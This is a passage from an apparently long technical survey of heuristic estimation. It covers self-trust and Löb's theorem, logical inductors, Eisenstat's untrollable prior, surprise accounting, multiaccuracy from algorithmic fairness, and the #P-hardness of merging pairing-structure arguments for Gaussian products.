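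The proof uses a template for formulas with k clauses, whose input specifies both the values of the variables and which of them to negate. The estimator receives a proof that the template accepts exactly (7/8)ᵏ of its inputs, and 8k short proofs, each showing that the template rejects every input that makes a given clause fail in a given way. The estimates for the inputs covered by each short proof must average 0 and cannot be negative, so they are all 0. The estimates for the remaining inputs cannot exceed 1 and must add up to the proved total, so they are all 1. Since the estimator is right about every input, linearity forces its estimate for any formula to be the exact fraction of assignments of its variables that make it true, which gives the number of solutions.

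A general proof that all acceptance probabilities lie between 0 and 1 would be very short, so an efficient estimator cannot respect every general proof unless P equals PP. The earlier derivation that more arguments reduce the expected squared error used two general arguments, one about squares and one about algebra. The theorem limits which general arguments an efficient estimator can accept, but it does not exclude these two in particular.

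### Löb's theorem and self-trust

Iterated estimation requires an estimator to put a kind of trust in its own later output, and self-trust is known to cause problems in logic. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, applies to proof systems strong enough for basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove that conditional for every statement P could therefore prove that 1 = 2.

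The verifier's statement, "If V(x, π) = 1, then x", avoids the problem because it concerns one particular purported proof, which V can check. Löb's theorem concerns the stronger claim that any proof of P, however long, would be correct. Iterated estimation is closer to the verifier's statement because it refers to one particular set of arguments. It also does not require an estimate to be correct, and the estimator may expect large errors as long as they average to zero. So the theorem does not directly rule out an estimator that satisfies the rule.

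Self-reference can still cause a contradiction by a simpler route. Programs can reproduce their own text, so there is a program q that writes out the expression q − 1, runs the estimator on it with the arguments Π, and outputs the resulting estimate. Let Y be the expression q − 1. By linearity and the rule on constants,

G(Y | Π) = G(q | Π) − 1

But the output of q is the estimator's own estimate of Y. If iterated estimation applies to q, then

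G(q | Π) = G(Y | Π)

No two numbers can satisfy both equations.

Taken literally, the rule covers the expression G(Y | Π) with Y and Π written out inside it, so it does not apply to q, a different program that gives the same output. The estimator avoids the contradiction unless it has to treat the two as equal, which respect for proofs would require if an argument in Π proved them equal. Such an argument would have to quote all of Π while being part of it, which is impossible if sets of arguments must be written out in full. The argument can exist if an expression can refer to a set by a shorter description, such as a program that prints it. In that case, iterated estimation contradicts the older requirements if it also covers expressions that use such descriptions.

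The same example shows that special-casing can work only for expressions written in certain recognisable forms. An estimator that recognised its own output under every description, and always gave the answer that iterated estimation requires, would violate linearity or get a constant wrong.

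## Estimates about computations not yet run: logical induction and its rivals

Long before ARC's work, philosophers looked for coherent credences for people who have not finished calculating. The probability axioms require B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B, even for someone who has not worked out the implication. In 1967 Ian Hacking suggested relaxing the rule in that case. In 2004 Haim Gaifman developed probabilities for arithmetic that have to cohere only over a limited set of sentences and the deductions available within it.

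In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) object that relaxing the rule still doesn't determine what probability to assign before there is a proof. They start instead from the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Avoiding every sure loss would require omniscience, so they rule out only the losses that a bookmaker with limited computing power could inflict repeatedly.

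### A market in mathematical statements

A logical inductor sets a price between $0 and $1 every day for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price works as a probability. A separate program, the deductive process, releases theorems. For example, by day n it might have released every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

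Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at the posted prices. A trader is efficient if it can write its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Each day, its cash and shares have a value in every world that the theorems released so far have not ruled out by propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all such worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

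Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 100, the trader was never more than $50 down in the worst world. From then on it gains 50 cents a day, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will settle. If "φ or ψ" is a theorem, but neither φ nor ψ is provable, ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

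Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Their algorithm lists the efficient traders, gives each a budget, and combines them into one fund in which traders later in the list have smaller stakes. It then searches for prices at which the fund can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which keeps the fund's total gains below $1. Such prices exist because the definition requires traders to respond continuously to prices. A trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must therefore do neither at some price in between.

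Some trader can exploit any regularity that an efficient method can detect, so the prices have to reflect it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives this as the intuitive reason why logical inductors reason well. The same argument rules out an estimator that ARC's two rules allow, the one that assumes unknown digits average 7. If a market kept pricing an endless supply of square-root digits at 7, a trader could sell them and gain about 2.5 per digit. For the digits of π, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability a logical inductor assigns to a remote digit being 7 approaches 10%, as long as no efficient method can predict those digits.

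### Theorems about later estimates

The theorems on self-trust concern sequences of questions rather than single ones. Let X₁, X₂, … be quantities between 0 and 1 that an efficient program can write down, though perhaps not evaluate. For instance, Xₙ could be the sum of the sixth digits of the square roots of the twenty integers starting from n, divided by 180 to keep it in range. Eₙ is the market's expectation on day n, calculated from that day's prices. The sign ≈ means that the difference between the two sides tends to zero as n grows. The later day m depends on n, and a program must be able to compute it from n in time polynomial in m.

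The theorem called Iterated Expectations concerns a single day:

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₙ(Xₙ))

The market's estimate of its own current estimate approaches that estimate. A second theorem, Expected Future Expectations, replaces the inner estimate with a later one:

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ))

No Expected Net Update is the same result for the probabilities of a sequence of sentences φₙ:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ))

These are close relatives of iterated estimation, with an earlier and a later day in place of the smaller and larger sets of arguments.

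Error orthogonality has a counterpart too. Let wₘ be any number between 0 and 1 that an efficient program can specify as a continuous function of the prices up to day m. Then

Eₙ(Xₙ · wₘ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ) · wₘ)

If we move everything to one side, linearity gives

Eₙ((Xₙ − Eₘ(Xₙ)) · wₘ) ≈ 0

The first factor is the error of the later estimate. The second can be the market's estimate of another quantity, made on the same later day. So under the day-n market's expectations, the later error is uncorrelated with the information already reflected in the later market's estimates, as error orthogonality requires.

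The Self-Trust theorem resembles the reflection principle, but it sets only a lower bound. Choose a threshold pₙ for each sentence, and let Iₙ indicate whether the later probability Pₘ(φₙ) exceeds it. The indicator is 0 up to the threshold, rises in a straight line to 1 over a narrow margin, and stays at 1 from there on. Then

Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Iₙ) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(Iₙ)

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and ≳ means that any shortfall on the left tends to zero. Roughly, the market's current probability for φₙ, conditional on its later probability for φₙ being above 95%, is at least 95%.

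The indicator is gradual because of self-reference. Consider the sentence "on day m, the market will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so a sharp threshold would require the market to give a known falsehood a probability of at least 0.5. The gradual indicator gives full weight to later probabilities clearly above the threshold and less weight to those slightly above it. When sentences of this kind refer to their own price on the current day, Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price converges to 0.5, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 0.5 it will fall on. The program q, which made iterated estimation conflict with linearity, does not arise here because the theorems cover only quantities that the axioms prove to lie within a fixed range.

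### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

None of these theorems constrains the prices on any particular day. If we replaced the prices on the first million days with nonsense, the market would still be a logical inductor, because an efficient trader would have only finitely many chances to profit from them. The theorems also don't constrain estimates of the original sum of twenty digits, which is a single quantity, until the deductive process has calculated it. ARC's rules, by contrast, require exact equality for every expression and every pair of nested argument sets.

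Nobody can calculate a general deadline for convergence, either. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any level below 100%, a day after which the sentence's price must exceed that level if the sentence is provable. We could then test any sentence by searching at the same time for a proof and for a level that the price fails to exceed after its deadline. The first search would succeed if the sentence is provable, and the second would succeed if it isn't, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. We could therefore decide whether any sentence is provable, which is known to be impossible.

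Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, but it exists, whereas ARC has no general estimator that meets its own requirements. Logical induction shows that a reasoner with limited computing power can expect no drift in its estimates and also be right about the digits, if it has unlimited time to learn.

### Track record or content

Christiano and colleagues also object that logical inductors reason inductively, an objection that would apply even to a fast logical inductor. A logical inductor receives a stream of theorems and in effect gives more weight to methods that have predicted past theorems well. A heuristic estimator is supposed to reason deductively, by working out what a given argument implies about a given quantity.

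A boolean circuit illustrates the difference. Suppose one argument proves that the circuit outputs 1 exactly when ten intermediate values are all 1, and that each value is 1 on half of the inputs. With no sign of any connection between the values, the estimated chance that the circuit outputs 1 should be 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If a second argument proves that two of the values are almost always equal, the estimate should double to about 1 in 512. It should double the first time anyone presents such an argument, because the argument itself contains the reason for doubling.

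According to Christiano and colleagues, a logical inductor would not automatically change its probability for the twin prime conjecture on noticing the heuristic argument for it, although it would learn to trust such arguments after seeing them make good predictions. Garrabrant and colleagues give a similar example, in which Srinivasa Ramanujan produces mathematical claims without proofs and G. H. Hardy slowly checks them. After enough successes, Hardy believes the next claim before he can verify it. His confidence comes from Ramanujan's record, so he would believe a claim even if he had never heard the reasons for it.

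The contrast is real but not sharp. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they are in the same position as a logical inductor, since they are trying to formalize a style of reasoning that seems to predict well in practice. The case for the presumption of independence therefore rests partly on its track record, even if an estimator built on it would never consult one. The objection matters most where no record exists, as with outputs too rare to turn up in testing. A method that learns from outcomes would have to extrapolate to these from more common events, and logical induction sets no limit on how long it might take to do that well.

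### The untrollable mathematician

So far, we have assumed that nobody chooses the order of the theorems to influence the estimates. Logical induction's guarantees hold for any computable order, as long as every theorem eventually appears. An ordinary Bayesian who conditions on theorems is much easier to manipulate by choosing the order. Abram Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018) presents this problem and a solution by Sam Eisenstat.

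Let A be a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and suppose a mathematician gives it a probability of 1/2. A troll looks for a theorem of the form "A implies B" where the mathematician thinks B has at most a 1/2 chance of being true, given A. If the chance is exactly 1/2, the theorem eliminates the possibility that A is true and B false, which had a probability of 1/4. The probability of A falls to (1/4)/(3/4), or 1/3. More such theorems reduce it to 1/5, then 1/9, and after ten theorems in total, to 1/1025. The troll can then switch to consequences of "not A" to push the probability back up, and repeat this forever without showing the mathematician anything false.

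The troll never runs out of theorems if the mathematician's probabilities are computable. Suppose there were no suitable B. Any provable statement follows from A, so every provable statement would have a probability above 1/2 given A, and every refutable statement would have a probability below 1/2. A program could then sort the provable statements from the refutable ones by calculating these probabilities, but no program that always halts can do that.

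The martingale property does not protect the mathematician from the troll. Beforehand, the mathematician had a 3/4 chance of learning that A implies B, which would lower the probability of A to 1/3, and a 1/4 chance of learning that it does not, which would raise it to 1, since "A implies B" is false only if A is true and B is false. The average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, so the mathematician expected no drift. But the troll knew that the second outcome was logically impossible.

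Eisenstat's prior treats each theorem as a sentence revealed by a random process. The process draws true sentences one at a time from a fixed distribution μ over all sentences, skipping any that contradict earlier ones by propositional logic. The probability of A is the chance that the process will eventually draw A rather than "not A". However many implications the troll finds, A could be the next sentence drawn as long as A and "not A" both remain possible, so its probability cannot fall below μ(A). For the same reason, it cannot rise above 1 − μ(not A).

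After any history, even one the troll arranged, exactly one sentence comes next. The possible next sentences therefore form a partition, and the law of iterated expectations applies at every step. The probability also eventually converges, for a reason given in the discussion under Demski's post. Some large but finite set of sentences is almost certain to contain everything nature will draw before it reaches A or "not A". These sentences have only finitely many logical relations among them, and once the mathematician has seen them all, a new theorem linking A to a sentence outside the set barely changes the probability of A.

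This protection is weak for most statements. The values of μ add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a value above 0.01. As one reader objected in the discussion, the troll can still move the probabilities of all the others across nearly the whole range. The prior also assigns some probability to contradictions that propositional logic cannot detect. It does not adjust to being trolled either, and after a long run of one-sided theorems it still treats the next one as an ordinary draw from μ. Demski still considered logical induction, which is untrollable but not exactly Bayesian, the better treatment of uncertainty about mathematics.

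### Cherry-picked arguments

ARC's estimator has the same weakness. Someone can raise its estimate to 109.5 by revealing only the nine square-root digits that are 5 or more. Unlike the troll, who exploits implications between statements, this person only has to choose which numbers to leave out of a list.

Selection also limits iterated estimation, which is reasonable only for a set of arguments chosen without regard to what they show. Suppose we ask the estimator, before it has seen any digits, what it would estimate after seeing proofs of all the digits that are 5 or more. Half the digits should qualify, and these average 7. Its estimate for each of the rest would stay at 4.5. The later estimate should therefore average 20 × (0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 4.5) = 115. Iterated estimation would require an answer of 90, which would be a bad prediction.

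An estimator given the selection rule would put the eleven missing digits between 0 and 4, with an average of 2, and estimate the sum as 60 + 22 = 82, closer to the true sum of 78. Its expected later estimate would be 20 × (0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 2) = 90, so the drift would disappear as well. G cannot make this correction, but a logical inductor has the advantage that it could learn to from a track record. If undisclosed digits kept turning out low, a trader who noticed could profit by selling them, and the prices would eventually reflect the bias.

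The problem also affects how far an estimator should trust itself. Christiano and colleagues discuss an estimator that would raise its estimate of X on learning that an argument for a large X exists, without seeing the argument. They think this kind of self-trust may escape Löb's theorem, since the estimator would treat the argument's existence only as a provisional reason. But among twenty random digits, some selection almost always raises the estimate above 90, so the existence of such a selection should not persuade anyone.

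### Surprise accounting

One proposed remedy is to penalize an argument for the choices built into it. ARC later developed this idea under the name surprise accounting, which scores an explanation by its total surprise, where lower is better. The total is the surprise that remains in a fact after the explanation, plus the surprise in the explanation itself. Surprise is measured in bits, and n bits is as surprising as n heads in a row from a fair coin.

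Christiano and colleagues introduced an early version in 2022 for a different purpose. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on every possible input. One can prove this by trying every input, but it is just as surprising that all those trials succeed as that the original claim is true, so the proof explains nothing. They do not know how to measure the surprise in an argument exactly, and use its length, |π|, as a stand-in. Their conjecture is that there is a constant δ such that, for every true statement φ and every misleading argument π⁻, some argument π⁺ satisfies

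|π⁺| − log G(φ | π⁻, π⁺) < |φ| + |π⁻| + δ

The logarithm term is the surprise that remains after both arguments. Under the inequality, a truth should always have a fairly short defence, though the defence may be longer if the argument against the truth is longer. Christiano and colleagues included |π⁻| to address cherry-picking, but they do not think it fully solves the problem.

The square-root digits show how the penalty would work. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine positions out of twenty, so naming one choice takes about 17 bits. Nine digits picked without looking would add up to 60 or more about 1.3% of the time, a surprise of about 6 bits. Citing the nine high digits as evidence of an unusually high sum therefore uses 17 bits of selection to show 6 bits of surprise. If the same values had appeared in the first nine positions, naming those positions would have taken almost no bits,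 and the surprise would have been genuine.

The accounts show that the argument is poor, but not what to estimate instead. The proofs fix nine of the digits, so any reduction from 109.5 has to come from the other eleven. Returning to 90 would mean estimating those at about 2.7 each. The estimate for the digit of √102, which is 4 but was never revealed, would then fall because of a proof about √101. The 2022 requirement of indifference to irrelevant arguments seems to forbid this.

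## Errors that average out over a distribution of problems

Iterated estimation and error orthogonality assess an estimator's errors using its own estimates, so an estimator with a bad starting assumption can still satisfy both rules. Christiano and colleagues also tried to formalize the principle of unpredictable errors by choosing a probability distribution over similar problems and averaging the estimator's actual errors over it. They call this the objective approach, and the one based on the two rules the subjective approach.

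### Accuracy, multiaccuracy and self-accuracy

Let Y be a random expression from the distribution and f(Y) an estimate of its value. Let X be a predictor, meaning some other number that one can calculate from the expression, such as the first digit in a sum. The estimator f is X-accurate if

E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0

where E is the average over the distribution. With the constant 1 as the predictor, the condition is that the errors average zero, which is 1-accuracy. An estimator is multiaccurate for a set of predictors if it is X-accurate for every X in the set. It is self-accurate if the condition holds with f(Y) itself as the predictor.

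Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with expressions of the form Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Consider the estimator 3c₂, which leaves out the first term. Its error is 2c₁, so

E[2c₁ · 1] = 0

E[2c₁ · 3c₂] = 6 E[c₁] E[c₂] = 0

E[2c₁ · c₁] = 2 E[c₁²] = 2

The estimator is 1-accurate and self-accurate, but not c₁-accurate. The error and c₁ both average zero, so their average product, 2, is their covariance. The Alignment Research Center describes an X-accurate estimator as having "the right amount of X". This one has too little c₁, and adding 2c₁ makes it exact.

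The same calculation for other estimators gives the following averages.

| Estimator | Error | Error × c₁ | Error × estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| 3c₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2c₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2c₁ + 6c₂ | 0 | 0 | −18 | 9 |
| 2.5c₁ + 2.5c₂ | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2c₁ + 3c₂ + 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

An estimator can have all three properties and still be further from the truth than one that doesn't. The estimator 2c₁ has all three and a squared error of 9, while 2.5c₁ + 2.5c₂ fails one of them and has a squared error of 0.5. Accuracy is also not transitive. The last estimator, Y + 1, is accurate with respect to Y, and Y is 1-accurate, but Y + 1 is not 1-accurate.

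### The link with squared error

An estimator is X-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of X cannot lower its average squared error. To prove this, add kX to the estimate, where k is any constant, and expand the square:

E[(Y − f − kX)²] = E[(Y − f)²] − 2k E[(Y − f)X] + k² E[X²]

If f is X-accurate, the middle term on the right is zero. The last term is never negative, so no value of k helps. If f is not X-accurate, choosing

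k = E[(Y − f)X] / E[X²]

lowers the squared error by E[(Y − f)X]² / E[X²]. For the estimator 3c₂ and the predictor c₁, this gives k = 2 and a reduction of 4, which removes the whole error.

The proof also works for several predictors when we replace kX with a weighted sum k₁X₁ + … + kₘXₘ. If f is multiaccurate, every middle term is zero, which leaves only the average of a square. So no weighted sum of the predictors can improve the estimate.

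Ordinary least-squares regression is therefore multiaccurate. Its estimate is the weighted sum of the predictors with the smallest average squared error, so adding any further combination of them cannot lower that error. The estimate is also self-accurate, because it is itself a weighted sum of the predictors, and so adding a multiple of it cannot lower the error either.

Self-accuracy on its own means that multiplying the estimate by a constant cannot improve it. The estimator 2c₁ + 6c₂ is not self-accurate, because multiplying it by 0.55 reduces its squared error from 9 to 0.9.

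### Arguments as programs

Christiano and colleagues had to redefine "argument" to apply these definitions to a heuristic estimator. The argument π₁₀₁ was a calculation of one digit of √101, which does not help estimate a sum that does not contain √101. Under the objective approach, an argument is a program that takes any expression Y from the distribution as input. The estimator G runs the program on each problem and uses the record of that run in place of the single calculation.

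G is X-accurate if some short set of arguments makes its estimate X-accurate, and the estimate stays X-accurate whatever other arguments G also receives. "Short" means that running the programs takes at most polynomially longer than calculating X. Without this limit, the programs could simply calculate Y.

The counterpart of iterated estimation is 1-accuracy:

E[Y − G(Y | Π)] = 0

The counterpart of error orthogonality is self-accuracy, which for a heuristic estimator covers every Π′ contained in Π:

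E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(Y | Π′)] = 0

In both cases, an average over the distribution replaces the outer G. The second match is looser because self-accuracy covers only estimates of Y, while error orthogonality covers estimates of any quantity. Multiaccuracy can cover estimates of quantities other than Y.

These properties give objective versions of two earlier results. If an estimator is 1-accurate with both Π′ and Π, its earlier and later estimates have the same average as Y, so its revisions average zero. The other result concerns squared error. Let g₀ and g₁ again be the earlier and later estimates. Under self-accuracy, the later error is uncorrelated with both estimates in the sense above, so E[(Y − g₁)(g₁ − g₀)] = 0, and

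E[(Y − g₀)²] = E[(Y − g₁)²] + E[(g₁ − g₀)²]

Adding arguments therefore never increases the average squared error over the distribution. This equation concerns the errors the estimator actually makes, whereas the similar one derived from error orthogonality concerned only the estimator's own estimate of its error.

### What accuracy rules out

The objective approach also excludes the bad estimators that the two rules allowed. Suppose we pick twenty whole numbers at random between 1 and a million, leaving out perfect squares, and let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of their square roots. These digits are very nearly independent and uniform, so we treat them as if they were exactly that. One argument is a program that calculates the first of these digits, D. The table gives averages for four estimators that have run this program.

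| Estimate of Y | Error | Error × D |
|---|---|---|
| D + 19 × 7 | −47.5 | −213.75 |
| 90, whatever D is | 0 | 8.25 |
| 90 + 2 × (D − 4.5) | 0 | −8.25 |
| D + 19 × 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

The first estimator uses 7 as the average of the unknown digits. By its own estimates, its expected drift is zero, but its errors do not average to zero, so it is not 1-accurate. The second never updates and the third updates too much, and neither is D-accurate. Only the last estimator is both 1-accurate and D-accurate.

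Self-accuracy alone would not rule out the estimator that never updates. Its estimate is always 90 and its error averages zero, so their product also averages zero. Multiaccuracy rules it out by requiring the estimator to use D. This is why ARC regards accuracy as a possible completeness condition as well as a soundness condition. An estimator that is multiaccurate for a rich set of predictors has to take each one into account and combine them with the right weights.

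One way to do the merging is to regress Y on the estimates from all the arguments. The error of the merged estimate is then uncorrelated with every estimate based on some of the same arguments, so the estimator is self-accurate. However, calculating the weights can be intractable even with two predictors.

### Origins in algorithmic fairness

Multiaccuracy comes from research on predictions about people. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that predicts who will repay a loan. In a financially disadvantaged community, repayment is less likely on average, and a learning algorithm might give every member the same low probability. That probability could be right on average for the community but too low for the members who would repay.

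One remedy is to require predictions to be right on average in many groups at once, including overlapping groups within the community. For example, the collection might contain every group defined by a combination of four attributes. In ARC's terms, each group corresponds to a predictor that equals 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, use a more general version in which a predictor can take any value between −1 and 1, and the average only has to be within a small tolerance of zero.

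The collection cannot include every possible group, because then the predictions would have to be right for each individual. Kim and colleagues therefore restrict it to groups that a learning algorithm can find. Their method fits a simple model to the errors of an existing predictor, uses any pattern it finds to correct the predictions, and then repeats the search. They tested this on gender detection from photographs, income prediction and a partly simulated medical diagnosis task. Accuracy improved for minority groups even though the method had no explicit information about who belonged to them. A similar correction works for some infinite sets of predictors. It fits a flexible model, called a kernel regression, to the errors and subtracts the model's output from the predictions.

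Being right on average in a group is still a weak requirement. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a group in which everyone has a probability of 1/2, but the predictor gives half of them 1 and the other half 0. The average is correct even though the predictor treats identical people differently. This predictor fails self-accuracy, because the error times the prediction averages −1/4 instead of 0.

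Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used a stronger condition, calibration. Among the people for whom the prediction is v, the true probabilities should average v or very close to it. Multicalibration requires this within every group in the collection. Exact calibration implies self-accuracy, but self-accuracy does not imply calibration. Suppose an estimator returns 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and the true values in those three cases average 2, 0 and 4. The errors are 1, −2 and 1, which sum to zero. Multiplied by the estimates, they are 1, −4 and 3, which also sum to zero. The estimator is therefore 1-accurate and self-accurate, but it is not calibrated, because the average true value differs from the estimate in all three cases.

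Calibration is therefore the closer counterpart of van Fraassen's reflection principle, under which a person also trusts each possible future estimate without adjusting it. The two accuracy properties that ARC matched to its rules guarantee less than calibration does.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proved that any predictor can be made multicalibrated with at most a slight increase in squared error. But learning a multicalibrated predictor can take a great deal of computation. In general, it is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding some rule that correlates with the data when a simple rule is known to do so. Computer scientists have good reasons to think that no fast method solves this problem in every case.

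### Barak's observers

In *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak combines a distribution with the beliefs of someone who has limited time to calculate. Barak's example is a network of n points that contains a hidden clique, a set of k points all linked to one another. The network determines whether point 17 is in the clique, but finding the clique could take far too long. An observer who has not looked at the network should give point 17 a probability of k/n of being in the clique. If point 17 turns out to have unusually many links, that probability should rise, because members of the clique tend to have more.

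Barak requires such estimates to be linear and to respect certain rules of inference, much like the 2022 requirements. They must also have the right average when the hidden clique is chosen at random, which is 1-accuracy. Barak and five co-authors extended this to all quantities that depend on the network through low-degree polynomials, which amounts to multiaccuracy with those polynomials as predictors. The estimate is itself such a polynomial, so it is also self-accurate. The difficult part was proving that the estimate of a square is never negative, a requirement that ARC's cumulant propagation fails.

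The main difference, according to Christiano and colleagues, is that Barak's estimates have to seem reasonable to a large class of observers fixed in advance, while ARC's estimates only have to be reasonable given the arguments the estimator receives. This narrower aim might let ARC's estimator handle a much wider range of arguments. But both approaches need a distribution, since Barak's condition is an average over the possible hidden cliques.

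### Which distribution?

Christiano and colleagues think the greatest limitation of accuracy may be that the choice of distribution seems arbitrary. The sum of the digits of √101 to √120 belongs to many families of problems. In the family of random sums described above, 90 is the right estimate before any digits are known. In a family of sums with unusually low digits, the right estimate would be lower. This is the reference class problem again, with mathematical problems in place of patients. Choosing the narrowest family doesn't solve the problem, because that family contains only this sum, which makes 78 the only 1-accurate estimate.

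The choice of distribution also affects how an estimator should use a given argument. In the example of 2c₁ + 3c₂, suppose c₁ and c₂ have a correlation of 0.5 instead of being independent. The estimator 3c₂ is no longer self-accurate, because its error times its estimate now averages 3. The best estimate that uses only a multiple of c₂ becomes 4c₂, even though only the probabilities of the expressions have changed.

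A defender of accuracy can reply that estimates without an explicit distribution also depend on assumptions of this kind. The starting estimate of 90, for example, treats all ten digits as equally likely, and the two rules don't favour it over 140. Stating the distribution at least lets other people examine the assumption. Some problems also have an obvious distribution, as with the random logical formulas in Neyman's experiment.

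A rich set of predictors can make the choice of distribution matter less. Suppose the distribution mixes several families of problems, and the set includes a predictor for each family that equals 1 inside it and 0 outside. A multiaccurate estimator then averages zero error within every family, so it would stay 1-accurate if we changed how common each family is. In related work on people, Kim and colleagues allow the distribution to match the real population or to give more weight to groups that have suffered discrimination, and they note that a small enough tolerance may still improve accuracy for groups with little weight. Within a family, however, the estimates could still be 10 too high for half the problems and 10 too low for the rest, as long as no predictor separates the two halves.

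These replies justify using accuracy to test estimators on a family of problems whose distribution people can agree on. But ARC wanted a standard for the best guess about a single expression, given a set of arguments, and the replies do not provide one. Christiano and colleagues accepted that a background distribution may be useful as "a crutch", but they wanted a standard that does not need one. For this reason, and because arguments are difficult to merge, they concluded that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for iterated estimation and error orthogonality.

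## Merging several arguments: tests on Gaussian products and matrix permanents

Linear regression can merge any set of estimates accurately if the weights can be calculated. Christiano and colleagues tried this on the average product of several normal variables and on the permanent of a matrix. For the average product, the weights can be intractable even with only two arguments. For the permanent, the weights are easy to find, but the merged estimate can be plainly wrong.

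### The average product of normal variables

Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be jointly normal random quantities with mean 0, so that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve centred on 0. Their covariances form a table C, where Cᵢⱼ is the average of ZᵢZⱼ. The task is to find the average of the product Z₁Z₂⋯Zₙ from C. This is one of the simplest estimation problems whose exact answer is intractable. It also contains the hard part of the more general problem of estimating the average output of a circuit that adds and multiplies numbers. Additions are easy to handle because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

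Leon Isserlis published a formula for the answer in 1918. If n is odd, the average is 0. If n is even, list every way of splitting the variables into pairs, multiply the covariances of the pairs in each case, and add up the results. For four variables,

E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃

This sum over pairings is called the hafnian of C. It has 3 terms for four variables, 945 for ten and 654,729,075 for twenty. Physicists call the formula Wick's formula, and recent work still uses it. *Approximating the Permanent of a Random Matrix with Polynomially Small Mean* (2026) is an example.

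An argument in this setting is a partial sum, which includes only some of the pairings. To test accuracy, Christiano and colleagues draw the covariances between different variables independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The diagonal of C does not affect the answer, so they make it large enough for C to be a possible covariance table. The product for each pairing then has mean 0 and variance 1. The products for any two different pairings are uncorrelated, because multiplying them together gives a term in which some covariance appears only once, and that covariance has mean 0.

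A single partial sum is therefore 1-accurate and self-accurate, because the missing pairings are uncorrelated with the included ones. The average product of two partial sums equals the number of pairings they share.

### Two arguments that share a pairing

With four variables, call the three products P, Q and R, so that the true answer is P + Q + R. Suppose one argument gives A₁ = P + Q and another gives A₂ = Q + R. Regression looks for weights β₁ and β₂ that make the error of β₁A₁ + β₂A₂ uncorrelated with both arguments. Each argument covers two pairings and they share one, so the conditions are

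2β₁ + β₂ = 2

β₁ + 2β₂ = 2

Both weights are 2/3. The merged estimate is (2/3)P + (4/3)Q + (2/3)R, and its error is (P − Q + R)/3. Each of the three terms contributes 1/9 to the expected squared error, for a total of 1/3.

| Estimate | Error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | P + Q + R | 3 |
| A₁ | R | 1 |
| A₂ | P | 1 |
| A₁ + A₂ | −Q | 1 |
| (A₁ + A₂)/2 | (P + R)/2 | 1/2 |
| (2/3)(A₁ + A₂) | (P − Q + R)/3 | 1/3 |

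Adding the two arguments counts Q twice, while averaging them counts only half of P and half of R. Regression finds the best compromise among weighted sums of the two totals. Someone who knew Q could do better, because A₁ + A₂ − Q is exactly right. But for large n, the shared part may be too complicated to calculate, or even to count.

### Why the weights can be intractable

An argument can cover very many pairings and still be quick to calculate. Suppose we divide twenty variables into five groups of four and pair them only within their groups. There are 3⁵ = 243 such pairings, but their sum is the product of five brackets with three terms each. Christiano and colleagues call a compact description like this a pairing structure. It combines single pairs using products, which join pairings of separate groups of variables, and unions, which put together two non-overlapping sets of pairings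 of the same group. The time to calculate the sum depends on the length of the description rather than the number of pairings.

Let M and N be the numbers of pairings in two structures, and K the number they share. The regression weights are

β₁ = N(M − K)/(MN − K²)

β₂ = M(N − K)/(MN − K²)

M and N are easy to calculate, so the only difficulty is K. No method of finding the weights avoids this difficulty, because anyone with the weights could recover K from the equation Mβ₁ + Kβ₂ = M (or, if β₂ is 0, from K = N).

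Christiano and colleagues prove that calculating K is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula. Their proof turns a formula into two pairing structures. The formula is a list of clauses, each joining three conditions with "or", and a solution must make every clause true. Each occurrence of a variable in a clause gets its own four indices. The structures use two of the ways to pair these indices, one for "true" and one for "false".

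The first structure forces all occurrences of a variable to agree, so it has one pairing for each assignment of truth values. The second structure allows, for each clause separately, the seven of eight combinations that make the clause true, but a variable can be true in one clause and false in another. A pairing that belongs to both structures is a consistent assignment that makes every clause true, so K is the number of solutions.

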